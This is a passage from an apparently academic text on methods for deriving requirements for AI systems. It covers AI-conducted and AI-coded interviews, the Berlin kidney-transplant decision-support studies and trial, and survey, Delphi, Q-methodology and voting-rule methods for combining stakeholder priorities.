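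| Students who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took 3 seconds to ask the next question, compared with 39 for the human interviewers. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about three quarters of a point on specificity. Guven and colleagues also discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the software repeated questions and in one case wrote long passages unrelated to the interview, so the results describe the system after it was repaired.

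The comparison leaves open whether an AI interviewer can recognise which of an expert's remarks to pursue. A student talking about homework is easy to follow, but a neurologist's aside about a lab value may deserve ten minutes of questions from an interviewer who understands it. Guven and colleagues point out that typing put the human interviewers at a disadvantage, but they also used a small model that ran on their own computers, so a stronger one might do better. In the two studies described in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants instead spoke to an AI interviewer on their own devices, in a language of their choice and with no researcher present. The paper lists shallow follow-up questions and misunderstood answers among the risks.

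Researchers have tested AI more often as a coder of interviews. Mayring gave ChatGPT the interview with the teacher in March 2024. Even with his exact question and rules, version 3.5 missed three of his six categories. A day later, the same instructions produced ten items instead of five, and some of them were not stresses. Version 4 also gave him different answers to identical requests. These models are now old, and newer ones have done much better.

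*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.0) between a model and human coding for 23 interview transcripts. The task was easy, because the model only had to decide whether each of three topics came up anywhere in a transcript. Hill and colleagues tested a harder task, which was to apply ten codes to a transcript of seven patients and members of the public discussing a planned AI tool to support physical activity for people with chronic conditions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, a coding application called QualiGPT and two human analysts coded the transcript, and the researchers compared their coding with that of the expert panel.

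The models agreed with the panel on 93.5% of the decisions and the humans on 92.7%, with a kappa of 0.34 for both. Hill and colleagues correctly conclude that the models were no worse than people at this task, but neither group was good at it. The models found only 30% of the passages the panel had marked, and the humans found 34%. When the task was to develop new codes, only ChatGPT-5 met the researchers' standard for being no worse than people. The models seldom invented evidence, but about 12% of the passages they cited had some fault, often that the speaker was a researcher rather than a participant.

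The models' coding also differed from the analysts' in what it picked up. The models coded one participant's question, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?", as a need for flexible programmes, while only one of the two analysts coded it separately. The analysts were better at recognising what support from other patients meant to people. A team that wants design requirements might find it useful that the models turn comments into needs, as long as someone also looks for concerns that are not yet feature requests.

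All these comparisons treat human coding as the standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this assumption with 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI platform. Three trained people and five models applied a scheme of 72 codes. On average, two people agreed on 52% of the codes that either had given a message, while a person and a model agreed on 30%, a gap that would normally count against the models. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing where they came from. In the human–model pairs where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human coding 51.5% of the time, a difference from half that could easily be due to chance.

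Results differed widely between codes, which the average did not show. The expert clearly preferred the models' coding for 12 codes and the human coders' for 15, most of which required inferring a teacher's intention. For one code about language skills, the human coders agreed fairly well with one another, but the expert endorsed the code in 61% of the disputed cases where a model had applied it and only 30% of those where a person had. The human coders had apparently all learned to apply the code too rarely. This supports the objection that coders can agree and still share a mistake, although the evidence comes from one expert's judgement and often from few cases per code.

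Some studies already use AI to draft their analysis. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Gemini 2.5 Pro coded interviews with patients, merged the codes into a draft list of 16 and proposed themes, and the researchers reviewed each step. For a small set of expert interviews, a cautious team could code the first three itself, as Samhammer and colleagues did, and have a model apply the revised scheme to the rest. Someone would then check every quotation the model cites and read the transcripts for what it missed. The team also has to decide where to process the data. Guven and colleagues ran their model locally, partly because sending confidential interviews to a commercial provider raises problems under European data protection law.

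### From categories to requirements

Categories record what experts talked about, but developers still have to work out what to build from them. Samhammer and colleagues did this with a table linking their nine themes to three "normative requirements": maintaining expertise and autonomy, roles in the clinical environment, and promoting explainability and meaningful interaction. The third, for example, draws on the themes of responsibility, transparency, and suggestions for improvement. The table shows how the requirements were derived, but they are about as general as the EU guidelines, and no developer could test whether a system meets them. Heinrichs and colleagues went a little further by ending each of their six themes with a statement of what the interviews suggested and a recommendation.

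A team can get closer to a testable requirement by starting from a narrower category. The invented neurologist wanted junior doctors to make up their own minds before seeing the prediction. A draft requirement could read, "By [date], the app shows its prediction only after the doctor has entered an estimate." Everyone can check whether the app does this. But the extra step takes time, and all five teams in the VALIDATE workshops worried about delays in stroke care. The developers might therefore require the estimate only in training cases. The interview doesn't mention this compromise, so the team should record it as its own decision and note which passages led to it.

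The number of experts who raise a category is a poor guide to its importance. If 12 of 14 physicians want a clearer screen and one has noticed that the software confuses two units of measurement, the developers should fix the units first. Interviewees can also help catch requirements that misrepresent what they said. The neurologist could read the draft requirement about junior doctors in a few minutes and might reply that it should apply to senior doctors too. Grosser and colleagues did not return the transcripts or the findings to their participants, which is easier to justify in a pretest than in a design project.

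## What did kidney transplant physicians want from an AI system, and did it help them?

The interviews with kidney transplant physicians were part of a larger project at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The physicians, computer scientists and ethicists who ran it also measured how well physicians predicted complications with and without the AI system. The system predicted complications better than the physicians did, but seeing its results did not improve the physicians' own predictions overall.

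People with a transplanted kidney take drugs that suppress the immune system. If the dose is too small, the body may reject the kidney, and if it is too large, infections become more likely. At check-ups three or four times a year, a physician has to weigh years of laboratory values, diagnoses and notes. The Berlin system uses these routine records to estimate the risk of a complication within the next 90 days.

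The developers chose a fairly simple model that adds up the results of 300 small decision trees. It uses about 300 features of each patient, and a hospital computer can train it in minutes. Physicians see a graph of the patient's risk score over time, with green, yellow and red zones. Two lists beside the graph show which features matter most to the model in general and which most influenced the current score.

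The group published two tests of this approach, one on infections and one on rejection and loss of the kidney. In both, four junior and four senior physicians read the past records of real patients whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Each physician estimated the risk for 15 patients without the AI and then for 15 different patients with it (120 assessments in each round), taking up to 30 minutes per patient.

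### The infection test

In the infection test by Roller and colleagues, 38 of the 120 patients developed a severe infection within 90 days. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed an infection had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.719, so it ranked about 72 of every 100 such pairs of patients correctly.

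| AUC for infection | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| All eight physicians | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Four juniors | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Four seniors | 0.677 | 0.615 |

The AI seemed to help the junior physicians and harm the senior ones, but the test was too small to establish this. Each group assessed only 60 patients per round. Each physician saw different patients in the two rounds, which kept them from remembering cases, but a group may have had harder patients in one round. Everyone worked without the AI first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the second round.

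With the AI, the physicians were less likely to predict an infection, but no better at telling which patients would have one. Among patients who went on to have an infection, they put the risk above 50% for about 45% without the AI and 37% with it. Among patients who stayed free of infection, false alarms fell from 31% to 17%.

Roller and colleagues also compared which infections the AI and the physicians found. They counted a physician's estimate above 50% as a prediction of infection and used a cut-off for the AI that balanced missed cases against false alarms. The AI and the physicians working without it found the same 16 of the 38 infections. The AI found another 11 that the physicians missed, the physicians found two that the AI missed, and both missed the other nine. Together they found 29, compared with 18 for the physicians alone. Physicians who could see the AI's score found no infection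 beyond these 29. Roller and colleagues regard the 11 extra infections as a strong argument for using the system to double-check physicians' judgements.

### The test on rejection and loss of the kidney

In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues (2022) tested predictions of rejection and of kidney loss, meaning the patient has to start dialysis or receive another transplant.

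| AUC | AI alone | Physicians alone | Physicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, all physicians | 0.747 | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Rejection, juniors | | 0.571 | 0.755 |
| Rejection, seniors | | 0.713 | 0.487 |
| Kidney loss, all physicians | 0.942 | 0.807 | 0.778 |
| Kidney loss, juniors | | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| Kidney loss, seniors | | 0.811 | 0.732 |

The AI's lead over the physicians was statistically significant for kidney loss (p = 0.005) but not for rejection (p = 0.063). The juniors' large gain on rejection was not significant either (p = 0.075). With the AI, the seniors did slightly worse than chance on rejection. Only 25 of the 120 patients had a rejection, so the seniors probably saw about a dozen per round, and misjudging a few could have changed their score considerably.

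The AI influenced the physicians' estimates. Without it, they averaged 6 points above the AI's score on a scale from 0 to 100. With it, the average difference disappeared, and the spread of the differences narrowed from 31 points to 24. The average shift was significant for the juniors but not for the seniors.

The counts for rejection help to explain how physicians could move their estimates towards those of a better predictor without predicting better themselves. The AI correctly flagged 14 of the 25 rejections, but physicians who saw these warnings put the risk above 50% in only seven of the 14 cases. Some of the warnings may have been yellow, which a physician could reasonably read as less than an even chance. Even so, physicians with the AI identified eight rejections in total, while physicians without it had identified 12.

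Roller and colleagues suggest that junior physicians may be more open to new technology and that senior physicians may have more confidence in their own opinion. This could explain why the seniors did not improve, but not why their scores fell, because a senior who ignored the AI should have done about as well as before. The fall may be due to chance or harder patients, or the AI may have disrupted a method that had worked well for the seniors.

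### What the physicians said they wanted

The 14 interviews that Samhammer and colleagues published took place after the test on rejection and kidney loss. In *Klinische Entscheidungsfindung mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, their 2023 German book on the project, Samhammer, Beck and colleagues write that all 14 physicians took part in the experiment, but the published scores cover only eight. None of these publications links each physician's interview answers to their scores, so readers can't tell whether a particular way of using the AI led to better predictions.

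Some physicians looked at the system's prediction first and then searched the patient's record for evidence. One of them said this gave her a direction at once and saved her work, and that her research always confirmed the prediction. That confirmation is not very reassuring, because 29 of the AI's 43 rejection warnings across the whole test were false alarms, and someone who searches a long record for signs of trouble will probably find some. Many others preferred to assess the patient themselves and then consult the AI as a second opinion. This took extra work, but one physician said she would otherwise become "lazy in thinking".

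When the AI disagreed with them, most physicians re-examined their own assessment, but some quickly went back to their first opinion if they could not understand the disagreement. One said she ignored predictions she found completely absurd. Ignoring them is sensible if they are wrong, but a correct prediction can also look absurd. In the test, the AI predicted six complications that nobody else did, and Roller and colleagues report that most of these were not obvious at first sight, even from a medical perspective.

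The interviewees agreed that the treating physician remains responsible for the decision. They saw the AI's score as one more value to consider, like a laboratory result. Some feared that nobody would be accountable for decisions made with AI if physicians did not take responsibility for them. They also hoped that the system would make responsibility easier to bear by giving them an additional justification. These two attitudes are compatible as long as the physician has thought about the score, but a physician who cites it mainly for protection has already given up some of the responsibility.

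The physicians wanted enough of an explanation to judge the result and pass it on to the patient, not an account of every step of the calculation. They felt that a bare number would not seem trustworthy. The lists on the screen only partly met this need. One of the five most important features for predicting rejection was the number of laboratory values from the last 60 days. Physicians order more tests when they are worried, so this feature probably reflected their colleagues' suspicions. Including it can improve a prediction, but telling a patient that she is at risk because she has had many blood tests is a poor explanation.

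In earlier work that Roller and colleagues describe, physicians explained their own risk estimates by writing about values that had been rising for months, symptoms the patient didn't have, and how fit the patient seemed. The explanations differed a lot between physicians, so Roller and colleagues doubt that one format will suit everyone.

The interviewees also wanted proof from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records. They wanted these studies to check whether the system is biased against certain groups, and they wanted hospitals to introduce it gradually. By this standard, the system they had just tried was not ready for use, because both tests relied on past cases.

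Some physicians worried that young colleagues would rely on the AI before they had gained experience and developed intuition. They described intuition as part of good medicine, especially where the evidence is incomplete. But juniors were the group whose scores rose with the AI, so a hospital could get better predictions from them now and have less capable seniors in ten years. A test with 30 cases per physician can't show whether this would happen.

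Finally, the physicians wanted more influence over the system. They suggested that it show relevant research and let them choose which of the patient's values it uses. After the infection test, some also wanted to give certain factors more weight. This would help when a physician knows that a value is misleading in a particular patient, but it would also let physicians adjust the model until it agreed with them, which would make its second opinion of little use.

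### How the researchers inferred three requirements

Each of the three "normative requirements" that Samhammer and colleagues inferred draws on three of their nine themes.

The first requirement is to maintain physicians' expertise and autonomy. It is based on their reliance on experience, their concern for younger colleagues and the critical distance they kept during the test. The second concerns roles in the clinical environment. Physicians make decisions with patients, senior colleagues, laboratory staff and nurses, who may hear things from a patient that the physician does not. The physicians expected an AI system to fit into this arrangement, and they saw explaining its results to patients as their own job. The third requirement is to promote explainability and meaningful interaction.

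Samhammer and colleagues draw on other work as well as the interviews to justify these requirements, because physicians' wish to keep their autonomy, for example, does not show that a system ought to preserve it. For autonomy, they use Noordegraaf's argument that professionals today earn their standing more through how they work with others than through formal independence. They conclude that an AI system should be judged by whether it helps physicians work with patients and colleagues. This goes beyond what the physicians asked for and slightly corrects it.

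For the clinical environment, they appeal to shared decision-making, in which physician and patient choose a treatment together. For meaningful interaction, they cite Holford, who argues that AI systems should not make decisions that carry great responsibility alone, even if their decisions are no worse than a person's, because this would deprive people of the experience with difficult situations that they need to handle new ones.

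Samhammer and colleagues treat physicians' habit of ignoring absurd-looking advice as a sign that physicians need better explanations. Someone with a different theory could have drawn different conclusions from the same interviews. For example, someone who thinks only the accuracy of predictions matters could see the habit as a fault that training should correct.

These requirements are too general to test, so the table below lists principles from the EU guidelines, what each meant to the Berlin physicians, and a specific version that a hospital could check. The last column, including its numbers, is my suggestion and does not come from the Berlin group.

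| Principle | Local meaning for the physicians | Testable requirement (author's own) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Physicians form their own judgement and keep gaining experience. | Twice a year, junior physicians assess 30 past cases without the AI, and their average AUC does not fall below its level before the hospital introduced the system. |
| Transparency | A physician can explain the result to a patient. | After the consultation, at least 8 of 10 patients can say what the score predicts and give one reason for it. |
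| Robustness and safety | A prospective study has shown that the system works. | In a prospective study, physicians with the AI detect at least 10% more rejections than physicians without it, with no more than three extra false alarms for each additional rejection. |
| Fairness | The system is not biased against certain groups. | In the same study, the share of rejections that the AI detects differs by no more than 5 percentage points between women and men. |
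| Accountability | The treating physician answers for the decision. | For every red warning, the record names the physician who decided and gives the reason for following or overriding it. |

Physicians in the 2022 test detected fewer rejections with the AI than without it, so the system would have failed the robustness requirement if that test had been such a study. The transparency requirement needs the same extra check as VALIDATE's explanations, because a patient can repeat a reason that misdescribes the model. None of the nine themes is about privacy, although the system processes years of medical records, so a team that took its requirements only from these interviews would have left privacy out.

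### Showing the prediction after the physician has judged

Both performance papers suggest that the system might work better if physicians saw its result at the end. The infection paper proposes that the physician first examine and treat the patient as usual. The system would then raise an alarm only if it had detected a risk that the physician had missed. The physician would form an opinion without influence from the AI, as many interviewees preferred, and would be interrupted less often than by a system that comments on every patient.

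Physicians alone found 12 of the 25 rejections and raised 16 false alarms. If they had also acted on every warning from the AI, they would have found 19. Roller and colleagues report that about a third of the combined alarms would have been correct, which implies about 39 false alarms. Seven more patients would have received attention in time, but there would have been about 23 more false alarms, or roughly three for each additional rejection found. The trade-off was better for kidney loss. The share of cases found would have risen from 63% to 81%, and about half of the alarms would have been correct, as before.

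The AI would probably raise more false alarms for each correct one in a clinic, because the researchers had selected the test patients to include enough complications. If only 5 of 100 patients were about to have a rejection, the AI would, with the same error rates, flag about three of them correctly and another 29 patients by mistake. Many physicians would probably stop paying attention to the alarms after a few weeks.

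The calculation also assumes that physicians act on the warnings. The double check would raise an alarm only when the AI disagreed with the physician, and the interviews suggest that some physicians ignore a disagreement they can't understand. In the test on rejection, physicians did not follow half of the correct warnings, although they had not yet committed to an estimate. They might be even less willing to change their minds after finishing the treatment. An alarm would therefore be of little use without a reason that the physician could check in the record.

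Another limitation of the proposal is that it can correct physicians who underestimate a risk but not those who overestimate it. Without the AI, physicians wrongly expected an infection in 31% of the patients who stayed free of it. A physician who reduces the drugs for such a patient makes a rejection more likely, and the system would not flag the mistake.

Neither test compared showing physicians the score at the start with showing it only after they had saved their own estimate, so the argument for the double check is a calculation from separate predictions. Samhammer and colleagues write in their book that only experience can show whether physicians should have to record their own view first, and that the answer could affect the quality of diagnoses and legal liability. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning physicians to one order or the other.

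### A trial in routine care

The group's next major test was PRIMA-AI, a randomised trial with current patients. It tested whether the AI would prompt physicians to talk with patients about what to do if the kidney failed (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*). According to *Decisional preferences and distress among kidney transplant recipients with impaired graft function* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026), 57% of transplant recipients eventually lose the kidney and the others die while it is still working.

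The trial included 76 patients whose transplanted kidneys were already working poorly. All received the usual care, and for 36 of them the physician could also open a tab in the patient record that showed the risk of losing the kidney within a year. The trial's protocol, *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care* (2024), recommended that physicians tell patients about a high risk, discuss dialysis and another transplant with them, and prepare for the option each patient preferred.

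The AI made no difference to the number of conversations. After 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in the AI group (39%) remembered such a conversation, compared with 16 of the 40 in the other group (40%). The model reached an AUC of 0.923 among these patients, so poor predictions don't explain the result. But most physicians hardly used it. One reported using the score at every visit, and all the others reported using it at no more than 30% of visits.

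The trial may have missed a small effect. The researchers planned for 122 patients but recruited 76, and 23 of those did not complete the study. They also expected only 10% to 15% of patients in ordinary care to report a conversation. The figure was 40%, possibly because physicians already discuss the future with patients whose kidneys are failing, and this left less room for the AI to make a difference.

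The physicians had practical reasons for not using the score. They lacked time, the score was in a separate tab, and they often saw no need for it or no immediate effect on treatment. Roller and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2023. Their model predicted whether a complication would occur within 90 days, but a physician may want to know whether the patient needs treatment now or when the next visit should be.

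In the 2022 interviews, physicians at the same hospital were interested in AI and had many ideas for improving it, but when a related system was introduced into daily work, most did not open it. The two groups may not have been the same people, and the experiment may have encouraged the interest expressed in the interviews. Still, the trial suggests that asking physicians what they think of a tool is a poor way to find out whether they will use it.

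Osmanodja and colleagues now recommend showing the score where physicians write their notes, linking high scores to specific next steps, and informing patients. They point to a trial in cancer care that combined risk predictions with weekly lists of high-risk patients, text messages, and emails comparing each clinician with colleagues. Clinicians in that trial did have more conversations about serious illness. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026), also from the Berlin group, reports 36 interviews with transplant patients, many joined by a relative or another support person.

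PRIMA-AI did not test the double check, because physicians did not have to record their own estimate and received no alert if they overlooked a high score. The developers had considered alerts but decided against them because several physicians thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work, which alerts might have disrupted. After the trial, physicians gave the lack of alerts as one reason for not using the system.

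## How can the attitudes of many people be measured, ranked and combined?

The interviews in Berlin showed what 14 physicians wanted from a prediction tool, but not how widely other physicians share those wishes or which wishes should come first. Even if the 14 had been chosen at random and half of them held a view, anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of all physicians could hold it. If half of 500 randomly chosen physicians held it, the share among all physicians would be between about 46% and 54%. A study of that size normally uses fixed questions with countable answers, and interviews are a good source of such questions.

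### Surveys

Respondents in an attitude survey rate statements or values on a scale, for example from "not important" to "extremely important". Researchers then report the average, or the share of people who gave each answer. They often measure one attitude with several statements and average the answers, so that a single badly worded statement has less effect on the result.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed people to find out whether those who work on AI have the same priorities as the public. They recruited a sample of 743 Americans that matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They then removed anyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516, 607 and 140 people respectively.

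The researchers used four pilot studies to settle the wording. Participants did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, so the researchers wrote "safety" and "social good" instead. They also wrote "human autonomy" because "autonomy" by itself might make people think of self-driving cars.

Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values. They then rated values for AI used by a clinic, a bank, a marketing company and a streaming service, and said what developers should do when two values conflict. In the census-matched group, 76% put safety among their five, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When performance conflicted with fairness, the public split almost evenly. Across all three groups, respondents preferred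 performance in the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness in the bank and the marketing company.

Jakesch and colleagues calculate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference in how practitioners and the public valued fairness. In their sample, 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public. But the practitioners were volunteers, most of whom had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not represent the profession. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may have different priorities.

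Another weakness of ratings is that they don't make respondents choose between values. Respondents rated most of the values as very or extremely important, at least in the clinic and the bank. A development team that can build only two of seven safeguards learns little from hearing that people want all seven.

### Making people choose

Researchers can avoid this problem by making respondents choose. In pairwise comparison, people see two items at a time and pick the more important one. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 for three items to 55 for eleven, so each person usually sees only some of them.

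In best-worst scaling, people see perhaps four items at a time and pick the most important ("best") and the least important ("worst"). These two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A simple score for an item is its number of best picks minus its number of worst picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. If "explanation" appeared 200 times and got 80 best picks and 30 worst picks, it scores 0.25. The score shows only relative importance, because someone who thinks all four items are pointless still has to pick one as best.

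A discrete choice experiment is closer to a purchase, because people choose between whole products with several features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person imagined dealing with AI in medical treatment, a loan application or education, and chose 11 times between two systems. Each system came with four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in published guidelines.

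The researchers then estimated a coefficient for each principle. A system's value, V, is essentially the sum of the coefficients of its principles, and the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Privacy had the highest coefficient (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Solidarity came last and served as the zero point. The differences are small, which a ranking alone would not show. If two systems are identical except that one offers privacy and the other solidarity, the formula gives the first a 56% chance of being chosen. If the second offers justice and fairness instead, the first's chance falls to 51%.

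The average also combines people who differ greatly. Carroll and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by their patterns of choice. The last column shows the formula's result for each group.

| Group | Share of participants | Coefficient for privacy | Chance of choosing privacy over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 66% |
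| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 56% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 50% |

In the largest group, only responsibility made a detectable difference. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI. Boredom could also explain the result, because clicking at random produces coefficients near zero too, and the researchers checked attention only at the start.

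Privacy mattered much less to Chinese participants than to Australian participants, and Chinese participants were also the most likely to belong to the disengaged group. Culture could explain these differences, but the researchers recruited the Chinese participants through a different online platform, whose users may have answered less carefully.

The effects of context are easier to trust, because each person was randomly assigned a situation to imagine. Avoiding harm became more important in medicine, and fairness ranked first for loans. But participants chose between short descriptions of what designers intended, so their answers do not show how much accuracy they would give up for privacy in a system they had to use.

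### Finding shared viewpoints

Carroll and colleagues found their groups by analysing choices between ready-made combinations. In Q-methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, participants rank a whole set of opinion statements relative to one another. Researchers collect the statements from interviews or publications and narrow them down to perhaps 40. Each participant then sorts them into a grid with a fixed number of places, few at the extremes and many in the middle.

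In an invented example, each doctor sorts nine statements about what matters in a stroke tool, placing one at +2, two at +1, three at 0, two at −1 and one at −2.

| Statement | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives reasons for each prediction | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| The doctor judges before seeing the prediction | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| The family learns that software was involved | +1 | 0 | −1 |
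| Data stay in the hospital | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A trial has shown that patients benefit | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| It is equally accurate for women and men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It answers within a minute | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| It logs every prediction | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| It costs little | −2 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two doctors, we multiply their scores for each statement, add up the products and divide by 12, which is the total for two identical sorts. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. Doctors A and B have a correlation of 0.75, while C's correlation is −0.67 with A and −0.58 with B. A and B apparently both think doctors must stay in charge, while C mainly wants proof that the tool works.

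With more people, researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of people with similar sorts. They calculate a typical sort for each group and interpret it, ideally using comments the participants made while sorting.

The method shows which viewpoints exist, but not how common they are. Researchers usually choose a few dozen participants for their variety, so if 10 of 40 share a viewpoint, that doesn't mean a quarter of all doctors do. The grid also makes participants rank items against each other, so Doctor A may consider low cost important despite placing it at −2, just less important than the other eight items. Participants also can't express a view that the statements leave out.

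### Delphi panels

The methods described so far record what people think at the time they are asked. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can change their minds in between. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* traces the technique to the US military in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then respond to a revised set of questions. Anonymity is meant to keep strong personalities from dominating, which should help juniors like those who spoke less than their leader in the VALIDATE workshop.

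Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, used a modified Delphi process to write guidelines for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They grouped the recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality (working in new places), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The process took two years:

1. Six groups of three experts drafted 55 recommendations.
2. A panel of 72 rated them in an online survey. The organisers kept those with more than 90% agreement, merged some and dropped others, which left 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention.
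3. After another round of feedback, the list grew to 30, including six on general matters such as privacy and regulation.
4. The panel rated how strongly each recommendation should apply to research prototypes and to tools for clinical use, and then commented on a draft of the paper.
5. Another 44 experts, among them patient advocates and regulatory specialists, voted and commented.
6. Four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes.

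In the final vote, the 117 experts from 50 countries approved every recommendation with less than 5% disagreement. The *BMJ* published the guideline as *FUTURE-AI* in February 2025.

The process helped to produce this impressive level of agreement. In the second round, the organisers dropped recommendations that drew heavy criticism, especially those that prescribed specific methods. The panel also rejected a call for outsiders to do clinical evaluations, which it considered impractical on a large scale, particularly where resources are scarce. This may have been right, but a group that removes whatever its members dispute tends to produce fairly general advice. The last disputes were also settled in meetings, without the anonymity of a classic Delphi study, and the voters were co-authors of the guideline.

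The result does little to help a developer decide what to do first. In the 2023 version, 26 of the 30 recommendations are "highly recommended" for tools that hospitals will use. Testing explanations with the people who will read them is one of the four that are only "recommended".

The organisers decide what counts as consensus. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, a panel of 27 reached consensus on 55 of 63 items at a threshold of 80%.

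At that threshold, an item passes even if five of the 27 disagree, whereas only two could disagree under FUTURE-AI's 90% rule. The panel in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* included two patient representatives. If both had rejected an item that everyone else supported, agreement would still have been 93%, enough to pass under either rule. A reader who saw only the percentage would not know that both patient representatives had objected.

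### Turning rankings into a decision

Suppose a hospital asks five experts to rank three requirements for a stroke tool: an explanation of each prediction, proven benefit to patients, and privacy. Three experts rank explanation first, then proven benefit, then privacy. The other two rank proven benefit first, then privacy, then explanation. If only first choices count, explanation wins by 3 votes to 2.

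The hospital could also use the Borda rule, which gives points based on rank. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| | Explanation | Proven benefit | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each of the three experts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each of the two experts | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Under the Borda rule, proven benefit wins by 7 points to 6, although the experts' rankings have not changed. This rule favours what everyone finds fairly important, and two of the five experts put explanation last. A simple vote favours what a majority wants most. Choosing between the rules is a value judgement about how much the minority's strong reservations should count.

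The number of points given for first place can also change the winner. If first place earned 3 points instead of 2, explanation and proven benefit would tie at 9. With 4 points, explanation would win 12 to 11.

An option that cannot win can still affect the outcome. All five experts prefer proven benefit to privacy, so privacy cannot win. But if the hospital removes privacy from the list and gives 1 point for first place and 0 for second, explanation beats proven benefit by 3 to 2. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some power over the result.

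Experts can also vote tactically. If the three supporters of explanation pretend to rank proven benefit last, explanation keeps its 6 points, privacy rises to 5 and proven benefit falls to 4.

No rule avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once: it should work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the outcome. A team can still choose a rule openly, before anyone knows which option would win under it, and report whether another rule would have changed the result. Choosing a rule does not settle whether the developers must follow the result.

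### Models that vote for stakeholders

The charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people, and volunteers drive the deliveries. Many times a day, staff had to choose which organisation would receive a donation. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

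In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm with the charity's staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers. Of the 23 initial participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since their last donation.

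The researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose organisation A is 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and B is 30 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty. A participant who adds 1 point per percentage point of poverty and subtracts 1 point per minute of travel gives A 0 points and B 10, and prefers B. A participant who subtracts 2 points per minute instead gives A −10 and B −20, and prefers A.

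Participants could also set the weights directly, and they later chose whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The dispatcher, who makes the final decision, sees the total score and the average rank from each stakeholder group. The group averages can reveal a disagreement that the total doesn't show.

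In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also considered it fair. But all but one of them were white, and the people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

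The researchers also had to choose the eight factors before anyone could vote. They chose from those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study and for which reliable data existed, and left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have triggered prejudice. Such choices are defensible, but they limit what participants can express. Someone who thinks the charity should organise deliveries differently, for example, can't say so by comparing two recipients. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the example of an algorithm that assigns students to schools to argue that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control.

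### Does THEMIS weight its assessments by users' priorities?

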